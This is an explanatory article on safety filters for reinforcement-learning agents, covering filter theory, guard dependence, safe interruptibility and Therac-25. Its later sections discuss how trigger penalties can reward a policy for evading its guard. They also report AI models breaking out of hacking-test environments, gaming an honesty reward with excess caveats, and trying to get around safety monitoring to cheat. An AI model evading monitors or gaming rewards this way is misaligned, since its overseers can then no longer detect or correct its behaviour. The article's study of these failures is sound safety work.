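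In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where developers have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It accepts such tests as a way to assess the full extent of a model's hacking skills, and focuses on securing the environment where they run. It advises testers to use passwords and access keys that expire quickly and to try out their emergency shutdown in advance. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, so telling a model to stay inside the test network would not be enough to seal the network.

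AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume, after it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It had said in August that the new monitoring would flag or block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen. A guard of this kind can let an agent attack the practice network freely and still stop it from attacking anyone else.

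## The case for training and judging controller and guard together

According to the third view, if the warehouse robot will never run without its scanner, only the combination of the two is worth improving. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out that a policy trained with a filter learns on the same system that people will later evaluate. The policy may come to depend on the filter, but they write that this is not a problem if the filter stays on.

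The policy needs no information about the guard. A learning algorithm receives only the command, the resulting state and the reward. For the algorithm, a guard that changes "three metres per second" to "stop" is therefore part of the environment, like a slippery floor that makes the wheels spin. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes such situations in general, using a rule that gives the probability of each action being executed, based on the policy and the current state.

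Oh and colleagues prove that permanent filtering need not lower a policy's eventual performance, but their proof depends on a precise definition of a perfect filter.

### The filtered decision process

Their starting point is a decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward function and the discount factor γ. Oh and colleagues add a failure set F, which contains the states that must never occur:

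F = {s : g(s) < 0}

Here g(s) is a safety margin. In one experiment it is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle minus two centimetres, so coming closer than two centimetres counts as a failure. The probability of ever entering F has to be exactly zero. Much other work on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the average penalty for failures, and a policy can meet that limit while still crashing now and then.

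The largest safe set, written Ω\*, contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure forever. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 3 metres per second and is 1.5 metres from a person. It hasn't hit anyone, so it is not in the failure set. But it needs 1.8 metres to stop, so unless it can swerve, it has already left the largest safe set. The recoverable region in the Simplex architecture is similar but includes only the states from which one particular backup controller can avoid failure.

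An action is safe in a given state if every state it could lead to lies in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action φ(s, a) that the machine carries out. It has to meet two conditions in every state in Ω\*:

1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action and never replaces a safe one. This definition does not specify which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one.

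The filtered decision process is the learning problem a policy faces when its actions pass through such a filter. The policy can still propose any action a, but in state s the proposal has the consequences of φ(s, a). The reward, for example, becomes r(s, φ(s, a)).

### What Oh and colleagues prove

Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three parts:

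1. Safe learning: however badly the policy behaves during training, the machine never leaves Ω\*.
2. Convergence: an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. Optimality: if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that *any* safe policy could earn.

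The machine stays safe while learning because it starts in Ω\* and every action that passes the filter keeps it there. Learning converges because a fixed filter turns one fixed decision process into another, so the algorithm's existing convergence proof still applies. The proof's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold with the filter in place.

The proof of optimality relies on the filter never outputting an unsafe action and always passing a safe action that the policy proposes. A policy that chooses freely among all proposals therefore has exactly the same options as one that chooses only among safe actions.

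Write V(s) for the best return available from state s. In the filtered process it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. For the best safe policy without a filter, the equation has r(s, a) in place of r(s, φ(s, a)), and the maximum runs over safe actions only. Since the same actions are available in both cases, the two equations have the same content. An equation of this form has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so the best returns are equal in every state.

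The theorem's comparison is only with the best *safe* policy, so a policy that may take risks can sometimes earn more. In one *FAITH* experiment, for example, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. With a learned filter, it kept 97% of the return it earned without one, at a safety rate of 99.95%.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a machine chooses between three actions at every step. Action A is safe and gives a reward of 1, B is safe and gives a reward of 3, and C is fatal. The table shows the machine's reward for each proposed action under different guards.

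| Proposed action | No guard | Perfect filter that replaces C with B | Perfect filter that replaces C with A | Crude guard that replaces B and C with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | fatal | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the filter replaces C with B, both proposals earn 3, so the rewards don't favour B and the algorithm may learn a policy that always proposes C. The guarded system is then optimal, as the theorem guarantees, but without the filter the policy would destroy the machine on its first step.

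If the filter replaces C with A instead, C earns only 1 and training discourages it. Both filters are perfect and allow a best return of 3 per step, but the policy can learn very different habits under each. Engineers who care how the policy behaves without the filter can therefore improve that behaviour by choosing a less rewarding replacement, without lowering the best guarded performance.

The result also depends on which action the algorithm credits with the reward. The table credits the action that the policy proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic (a second network that estimates the future reward from each action) on the action that the machine carried out. When the policy proposes C and the filter substitutes B, the reward of 3 is then credited to B. This stops the filter from raising the estimate for C, but the algorithm never receives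 a sample of C, so that estimate is only a guess.

The crude guard in the last column blocks every fatal action, but it also blocks B, so the best return falls from 3 to 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the best total falls from 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to 10. More training cannot recover the difference, because the guard rules out the better policies. A version of the optimality argument still applies, since training can find the best policy among those the guard permits.

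### When many commands have the same effect

The tie between B and C is a simple example of a common problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that change an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Such a filter can change many unsafe actions to the same safe action. They call this action aliasing.

Suppose a filter caps the warehouse robot's speed at 1 metre per second near people, where the best speed is 0.8. Commands of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second all move the robot at 1 metre per second and earn the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the critic's estimates, but that slope is zero between 1 and 3. A policy that commands 3 metres per second may therefore never learn to command 0.8. The theorem guarantees that a best guarded policy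 exists, but a practical algorithm can still fail to reach it. Markgraf and colleagues add that optimal policies are rarely found in problems with continuous states and actions, which include most robotics problems.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w(a − φ(s, a))². With w = 0.1, a command of 3 metres per second loses 0.4 points and a command of 2 loses 0.1, so the score again rises as the command gets closer to the permitted speeds. In tests with policies that choose partly at random, Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties clearly helped with balancing a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. The penalties helped slightly with managing a building's energy use and made steering around obstacles slightly worse.

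Engineers can also build the filter into the policy. The training algorithm then calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the filtered action, instead of inferring the filter's effect from rewards. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same as when the filter is treated as part of the environment. For one family of algorithms, even the individual training updates are identical.

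With another algorithm, whose policies contain no randomness, building in the filter often worsened results on the harder tasks, and some runs failed to converge. After the researchers added correction terms, at least one built-in version always matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small robot with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside the wall. Exact methods for calculating a perfect filter work with only about six measurements. The robot receives 72 at each step in Goal and 40 in Circle, so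 the researchers had to approximate the filter.

They first trained a fallback policy solely to stay safe, along with a network that estimates how safe each state is. They used these to build two filters. The value-based filter switches control to the fallback policy if the network's estimate indicates that a proposed action is unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

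Two methods without filters served as baselines. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, modified to end a run at any safety violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep violations below a set limit on average. The researchers trained every method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

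The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and SAC had the most in Circle.

The safety filters did not reduce performance. In Goal, both filtered policies performed about as well as SAC, while CPO earned much less reward with the same amount of training and caught up only after training longer. In Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned significantly more reward than all the others, even after CPO had trained to convergence.

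The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. Preparing the fallback policy and the safety estimate took another two million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. A robot that trains on a real warehouse floor would need to do this preparation in a simulator or by some other safe method. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate way to predict the robot's next 100 steps. Both requirements are easier to meet when the obstacles are fixed pillars than when they are people.

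The good returns with the value-based filter are encouraging in a different way. That filter was imperfect, so the theorem did not guarantee them.

### Do crude guards meet the conditions?

The two-metre stop brakes too late at high speeds and too early at low ones. Learned guards such as Claude Code's filter also make both kinds of error, allowing some unsafe actions and blocking some safe ones.

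How much an over-strict guard reduces performance depends on whether the best safe policy needs the actions the guard blocks. Suppose a worker stands in a narrow aisle for a minute, and the robot could safely creep past, adding four seconds to the delivery. With the discount factor of 0.999 per tenth of a second used earlier, the bin would keep about 96% of its value. If the two-metre stop makes the robot wait out the full minute, the bin keeps only 55%. In a wide aisle, the robot could steer around the worker, so the same guard would reduce the bin's value very little.

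*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes excessive caution as particularly harmful where high rewards are available. The method therefore trains its filter more often on situations near the edge of safety that come from high-reward runs. Engineers with a hand-written guard could likewise focus on refining the rule where the machine gets the most reward.

Crude guards meet the condition that the filter must not change. A two-metre stop works the same way today as it did last month. A guard that learns while the machine is running, such as the one Maderbacher and colleagues built to reduce false interventions, breaks this condition while it keeps changing. *FAITH* trains its filter and task policy side by side, but holds the filter fixed during each policy update.

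Circuit breakers are a harder case because their response depends on past events. In Claude Code, the same blocked command can lead to a retry or a halt, depending on how many refusals came before it. Engineers can restore the condition by including the number of recent refusals in the state.

The theorem also assumes that the machine starts in the largest safe set and that nothing missing from the designers' model can push it out. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf one metre in front of a fast robot, there may be no safe action left, and a perfect filter is then undefined. In such cases, *FAITH* chooses the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. After a hard push, its humanoid robot stopped trying to stay upright and fell away from a person's position, protecting its own head and hands. *FAITH* restates the theorem of Oh and colleagues but warns that it is no guarantee for a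 learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

### Keeping the same filter

The guarantee of good performance also requires the same filter in deployment as in training. Suppose a policy trained with the filter that replaces C with B has learned to propose C every time. If engineers then install another perfect filter, one that replaces C with A, the machine stays safe, but its return drops from 3 to 1 per step and the policy is no longer optimal.

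*Turning Safety into Competence* tests a related mistake, training a policy without any filter and adding one only for deployment. Two simulated four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games. Policies from four other training methods, given the same filter after training, won between 40.5% and 53.5%.

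In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Adding the filter only after training clearly hurt three of the four methods. The win rate of the best one, which had trained by ending the game at each violation, fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies trained with the filter active won 77.5% of games. According to the paper, policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter constantly interrupts them. Even the policies trained with the filter, however, committed a safety violation in 10 to 12% of games.

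Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found smaller benefits when they trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They let a filter correct the drone's actions during training, penalised each correction, and started every flight from a state that the filter could keep safe. With the filter on in the final test, the drone scored up to 7.3% higher than one trained with neither filter nor penalty. But it scored only 2.0% higher than the best policy trained without the filter but penalised for breaking the safety limits. On a real drone the two differences were 20% and 1.5%. A simple penalty for breaking the limits thus achieved most of the performance gain, although it did not prevent violations during training.

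### Learning speed

The theorem describes the performance a policy approaches in the long run but not how long this takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In their Circle task, training with the rollout-based filter converged much faster than the other methods, probably because the fastest driving often leads into the wall and the filter kept the robot from wasting time there. The effect was weaker in Goal, where the robot can often reach its target without going near an obstacle.

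A filter can also reduce the number of training steps but make training take longer. In the drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, policies that trained behind the filter and started from safe states reached a good score with 2.5 times fewer steps. However, with all three changes to the training, each step took five times as long, mostly because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem before every action. On those figures, reaching the good score took about twice as long. In a more detailed simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, the filter took up a much smaller share of the time, and steps without it were only 13% faster. A crude guard like the two-metre stop needs almost no computing time, so it would avoid this delay, but it might slow learning by blocking useful actions.

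### If the guard fails

The theorem provides no protection if someone removes the guard or if the guard sometimes fails. A policy that always proposes B and one that always proposes C earn exactly the same reward behind the filter that replaces C with B. But if the filter misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the policy that proposes C has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, while the policy that proposes B is unaffected because it never needs the filter. A 100-step test of the guarded system would still give both policies the same score about 99% of the time.

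## Whether a policy trained behind a guard comes to depend on it

In theory, a policy trained behind a perfect filter could always propose a fatal action, because the filter would always replace it. Training experiments have produced milder versions of this dependence. Some policies trained behind a guard fail most of the time without it, while others do about as well either way. Much of the difference depends on what the training algorithm records when the guard steps in and whether it subtracts reward.

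### What the algorithm records

When the guard stops the warehouse robot from driving towards a worker at 3 metres per second, the training algorithm can record the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed, or both. Hamilton and colleagues set out the main options, which the table applies to the robot.

| What the algorithm records | Stored sample | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
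| Proposed action | 3 m/s, with a short delay | Driving at the worker looks almost harmless |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 3 m/s, with a short delay and lost points | Driving at the worker looks bad |
| Executed action | 0 m/s, with a short delay | The algorithm learns about braking and nothing about driving at the worker |
| Both actions | 0 m/s with the real outcome, and 3 m/s with an estimated outcome | The algorithm learns about both, if the estimate is good |

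Hamilton and colleagues tested the first three options and left the fourth for later work. Recording both actions would add little computation if the guard already simulates each proposed action before allowing it, because the same simulation can supply the estimate.

The training algorithm limits which action can be recorded. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm in robotics, is *on-policy*, which means it learns only from actions that the current policy chose. SAC is *off-policy* and can also learn from other actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore write that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can do the same, or they can treat the guard as an expert and record its action.

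A small calculation shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the policy picks speeds at random around a mean of μ = 3 metres per second, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2. After each sample, a basic on-policy algorithm changes the mean by

Δμ = ηA(u − μ)/σ²

Here u is the recorded speed, η is a small step size, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The guard's stop delays the robot, so let A = −0.1. If the policy proposed 3.2 and the algorithm records 3.2, the mean falls by 0.5η. If the algorithm instead records the executed speed of 0, the mean rises by 7.5η. The update treats braking as the policy's own choice and, because the advantage is negative, moves the mean away from 0, which makes the robot faster. PPO limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy but doesn't correct the direction.

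Recording the proposal avoids this mistake but doesn't teach the robot much. A proposal of 2.8 leads to the same stop and delay as 3.2 and raises the mean by 0.5η, which cancels the change from 3.2. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each trigger doesn't help as long as all the proposals trigger the guard, because 2.8 and 3.2 still score the same. A penalty on the square of the correction does lower the mean, because it takes more points from 3.2 than from 2.8. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with this kind of penalty.

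### Testing 880 policies with the guard on and off

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues ran an early systematic test of whether policies come to depend on a guard. They trained 880 policies in simulation, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and five training arrangements: no guard, no guard but a penalty for breaking the safety limits, and the first three options in the table above.

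There were also four types of guard. Two handed control to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and two changed the command as little as possible. Within each pair, one guard used a safe region defined in advance, and the other simulated what the backup controller could still achieve. The pendulum had only one guard, a Simplex guard that used simulation.

After training, each policy attempted its task 100 times, and the researchers compared results with the guard on and off. They concluded that policies *sometimes* come to depend on the guard. On the pendulum, nearly all policies kept the pole up for the full 200 steps either way, but PPO policies trained on executed actions did so only with the guard on and averaged 65 steps with it off. In the docking tasks, PPO policies trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of attempts even with the guard on, which fits the calculation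 above.

In two-dimensional docking, PPO policies trained behind the simulation-based Simplex guard succeeded in 92% of attempts with the guard and 34% without it. But policies trained without a guard showed a similar drop, from 73% when the guard was added for the test to 27% without it. A guard helps any policy that often breaks the limits, so a drop in success without the guard doesn't prove that training behind it caused the drop.

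Comparing different policies with the guard off is more informative. Policies trained behind the guard, with no penalty for breaking the limits, succeeded in 34% of attempts, no worse than the 27% for policies trained with neither guard nor penalty. Policies trained with the penalty but no guard succeeded in 93%. The guarded policies lacked a training incentive to stay within the limits, and removing the guard during training would not have provided one.

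A policy can also depend on its guard even if its success rate barely falls without it. With the Simplex guard that used a predefined region, policies not penalised for triggering it docked in 85% of attempts with the guard on and 83% with it off. But with the guard off, they broke the safety limits by flying too fast in 155 of the 230 steps of an average attempt. Policies penalised for triggers broke the limits in about one step out of 700.

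### How much the penalties helped

Penalising policies for triggering the guard didn't always work this well. In two-dimensional docking, penalised policies still triggered the simulation-based Simplex guard 108 times per attempt, and their success rate fell from 73% to 46% without it. In three-dimensional docking, penalised policies succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the same type of guard.

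The size of the penalty probably explains part of this. In the docking tasks, the policy lost 0.001 points for each step in which the guard intervened, and at least 0.1 for each step over the maximum speed. Docking earned one point, so a policy could trigger its guard 108 times and lose only about a tenth of that. In the set-ups where penalties worked best, the guard seems to have let the spacecraft exceed the maximum speed at times, so the larger penalty applied too. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size for future work, so the differences they found between penalising violations and penalising triggers may partly reflect the size of the penalties.

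In three-dimensional docking, the simulation-based guard that made minimal changes intervened at practically every step, and the spacecraft docked in about 3% of attempts however its PPO policy had been trained, with or without a penalty for violations. Three of the training arrangements gave identical average scores to four decimal places, presumably because the guard overrode the policies so often that their differences had no effect. With the guard off, the policies trained behind it never docked, while policies trained without a guard but with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of attempts.

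Chance also had a large effect. The PPO policies trained with neither guard nor penalty for two-dimensional docking had unguarded success rates between 20% and 47% across the four sets of experiments. The type of guard is unlikely to explain this spread, since none was used in training these policies. Differences of ten percentage points between other set-ups may therefore mean little. The SAC docking results are even less informative on this question, because SAC rarely learned to dock under any arrangement. The researchers suspect that this was partly due to the reward function, which was designed with PPO in mind.

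### A policy that works without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) set out in *CBF-RL* to train policies that would no longer need their filter. They work with humanoid robots, whose noisy sensors and limited spare computing power can make it difficult to run a filter on the robot itself. To avoid this, they use both a filter and a penalty during training.

The filter is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly a machine may approach danger. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot may approach it no faster than αh, where α is a constant that the engineers choose. With α = 1 per second, a robot may approach a shelf at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. The filter removes any excess speed towards the obstacle and does not change sideways movement.

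The penalty depends on the same excess speed, e:

penalty = e + 1 − exp(−e²/σ²)

The first term grows steadily with the excess. The rest of the formula rises quickly for small corrections and levels off at 1. With σ = 0.5, proposing 3 metres per second where the filter allows 2 gives a penalty of 1.98. Yang and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 100 in their navigation task, while moving towards the goal at top speed earned 20 points per step, so speeding towards an obstacle was never worthwhile.

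The task was to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Four policies were tested in 1,000 random layouts: one trained with both the filter and the penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. The table lists their success rates alongside those from two-dimensional docking with PPO and the simulation-based Simplex guard.

| Training | Hamilton and colleagues, guard on | Hamilton and colleagues, guard off | Yang and colleagues, filter on | Yang and colleagues, filter off |
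|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no penalty | 73% | 27% | not tested | 51% |
| Penalty only | 91% | 93% | not tested | 92% |
| Guard only | 92% | 34% | 99% | 39% |
| Guard and penalty | 73% | 46% | 99% | 93% |

In both experiments, training with the penalty made a large difference to how well a policy did without the guard, while training with the guard made a much smaller one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did about as well without the filter as the policy trained with only the penalty. The algorithm has to work out what the filter would have done to calculate the penalty, so the penalty-only policy in effect trained with the filter in log-only mode, where a guard records its decisions without acting on them.

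Using the filter as well as the penalty prevented collisions during training, which would matter on a real robot, and made learning faster. It may also have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion and tested the policies without the filter, the one trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

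The researchers then trained policies for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. The researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues describe the result as safe deployment without a filter. In the navigation test, however, their best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter and in 1.0% with it. The 7.3% rate is good for a policy on its own, but removing the filter would still lead to about seven times as many failures.

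### Why the drone still needed its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also combined filtering with penalties but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Without the filter, all of their drone policies broke the safety limits. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The researchers advise against removing the filter even from a policy trained with penalties.

The two tasks differ in whether unsafe behavior could increase the reward. The drone earned reward for staying close to a figure of eight that extended 5% beyond the area where it was allowed to fly, so the best-scoring flight without a filter would leave that area. In the navigation task, the robot gained nothing by hitting an obstacle. On the pendulum, where Hamilton and colleagues found almost no dependence, the reward was highest when the pole was upright and still, which is also the safest state.

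The researchers also judged drone and navigation policies by different standards. A drone policy counted as unsafe if it broke a limit at all, and a navigation policy that collides in some layouts would also be unsafe by that standard. The drone results give little reason to remove the filter, since the policies trained with it scored as well or better with it on.

Markgraf and colleagues tested their policies only with the filter on, so they did not measure dependence directly, but their analysis helps explain it. Through action aliasing, a policy can settle on a command that is safe only because the filter corrects it. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns the value of safe actions only, and its estimates for all other actions are meaningless. Removing the filter then removes the last stage of the policy, so there is no reason to expect what remains to be safe.

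They also compared two ways of applying a penalty. One penalises each correction separately, which pushes the proposed action towards the nearest safe one. It has no further effect once the proposal is at the edge of the safe set, where a small error is enough to make the action unsafe. The other also counts corrections later in the run, so it can teach a policy to keep well away from the edge. A warehouse robot trained this way could learn to slow down before it reached the scanner's range. The second method worked better in the tasks where safety and performance went together, while the first worked better in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

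The best penalty weight also varied. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights between 0.1 and 2. On the quadrotor, much the same weights did well throughout, but on the pendulum, the larger weights could seriously reduce performance when the filter was part of the environment.

### When interruptions change what a robot wants to do

A penalty deliberately teaches a policy about its guard, but there is also a case for keeping the policy from learning anything about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting earns 0.6 points and carrying earns 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is then worth only 0.5 points on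 average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its priorities.

When a guard interrupts a robot during training, the interruptions become part of the task the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if it would never be interrupted again. They call a learning algorithm *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, interruptions during training do not stop it from finding the policy that would be best without them. The definition covers interruptions by a person with a stop button and by an automatic guard that acts when a robot nears a cliff.

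Their second example shows how a learner can learn to avoid its guard. A machine starts in a state where action *a* earns 1 point and moves it to a second state, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves it where it is. In the second state, *a* again earns 1, but a guard sometimes forces the machine to do *b*, which earns 0 there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points, and always choosing *b* in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the guard interrupts at least half the time, *a* is worth less than 1.75. A learner that takes interruptions into account will then learn to choose *b* and never enter the state where the guard operates.

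Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that keep a table Q(s, a) of how much each action is worth in each state. After each step, both move the entry towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′
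- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the machine carries out next

In the example, Q-learning values the second place by the best action available there, even if the guard has just forced the other one. Its target for *a* is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so it keeps choosing *a*. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action whenever the guard intervenes, so its estimate for *a* falls below 1.75 and it switches to *b*. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and show that Sarsa, which is not, becomes so with a simple modification.

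The result depends on the algorithm recording the action that was executed. If it instead credits the outcome of the guard's action to the action the policy proposed, the guard again becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns its effects.

Q-learning must also keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the guard blocks some of them every time. The proof therefore allows the guard to skip some triggers, though fewer and fewer as training goes on. Under one permitted schedule, the guard acts on a trigger with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it would still skip about 7% of triggers after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten decisions a second. A smaller c reduces that share but slows exploration. A bumper scanner that deliberately failed to act on some detections of people would be unacceptable, so the theorem doesn't cover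 the guards that matter most in a warehouse.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that an on-policy algorithm can ignore a guard, as off-policy Q-learning does. Earlier researchers had suggested that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy decides which algorithms ignore interference. One on-policy version of Sarsa ignores the guard because it draws the next action in its target from the policy itself, instead of using the one the machine carried out. Ordinary Sarsa, also on-policy, can learn to keep away from situations where a guard is likely to act, but it does not adjust its immediate action to get past the guard. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward, can learn to do both.

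Ignoring the guard is desirable only if the reward function is right, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. If the reward function doesn't penalize driving at people, a robot that ignores its guard will never learn to work around it, but it will also keep proposing to drive at people indefinitely. The 2021 paper also mentions that an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging the robot's motors, because such damage also changes its actions.

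### When penalties encourage evasion

A policy can reduce a trigger penalty by behaving more safely. It can also find unsafe actions that the guard doesn't detect. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns g extra points if it gets past the guard, the guard catches a fraction d of attempts, and each one it catches loses p points. The average gain from trying the shortcut is

(1 − d)g − dp

With g = p = 1 and a guard that catches 80% of attempts, the average is −0.6, so training discourages the shortcut. If the guard catches only 30% of attempts at another shortcut, the average is +0.4, and training encourages that one. Tripling the penalty would make training discourage the second shortcut too, but training would still encourage a shortcut that the guard caught only 20% of the time.

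Under this formula, a larger penalty p makes the shortcut less rewarding but evasion more rewarding, because each percentage point by which a policy lowers its chance of being caught is worth 0.01(g + p) points. If the guard triggers less often as training proceeds, engineers therefore need a measure of safety that isn't part of the reward to tell whether the policy has improved or the guard is missing more.

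How serious this is depends on the guard. A laser scanner detects nearly everyone within its field of view, and a robot can do little to evade it except approach from a blind spot. A learned filter has many more gaps, and nobody can list them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* cites an experiment in which a policy learned to produce actions that fooled the learned filter checking them.

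Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with p = 0 the average gain is (1 − d)g, which is positive for any shortcut that sometimes gets past the guard. A more reliable solution is to stop rewarding the shortcut, so that g is zero or less and the policy gains nothing by evading the guard, with or without a penalty.

### Anthropic's training-time classifier

Anthropic faced this choice in the summer of 2026. After the incidents in its hacking tests, it built a classifier to detect when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In tests, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and built a similar classifier for training, modified "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring".

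The announcement does not explain the modification. Engineers could discard every run that the classifier stops, so that being caught neither earns nor loses points, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to bias learning. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 100 runs and the classifier stops 80 of them. If the engineers discard those 80, the other 20 still count with full reward, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever the model did in them.

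Anthropic tries not to train models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, because it worries that this would teach them to hide their real reasoning. In spring 2026 it found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Earlier that year, a model in training had learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days before and changed the training tasks.

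That response used the warning signs to repair the training instead of adding a penalty. Anthropic did the same on a larger scale in April, when it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them.

An Anthropic experiment suggests why such repairs matter for guards. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In later simulations, this model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations it ran for comparison. The experiment did not test trigger penalties, but it indicates that a model can learn to work around guards simply because cheating has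 been rewarded before.

Repairing tasks also has a weakness, because it relies on people to act on the warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging problems faster than its staff could deal with them, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

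## Whether guards hide a policy's failures from its testers

In the 1980s, a radiotherapy centre in Chicago missed a correct warning, as Anthropic's reviewers later did. A software fault kept tripping the fuses on its treatment machine, a Therac-20, and the centre had overlooked this for as long as it had owned the machine. The same fault killed two people on the machine's successor, the Therac-25.

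### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were accelerators that treated tumours near the skin with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together their history from lawsuits and government files. The Therac-20 was an older machine with a computer added for convenience. It could run without the computer, and it kept its mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. When the Canadian company AECL designed the Therac-25, it reused some of the Therac-20's software but decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, leaving much of the job of keeping patients safe to the software.

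The fault depended on timing. Operators often typed the wrong treatment mode, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. If they did this fast enough, one part of the program picked up the correction, but another part had already finished reading the entries and missed it. The machine could then set its turntable for one kind of treatment and its beam for the other, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

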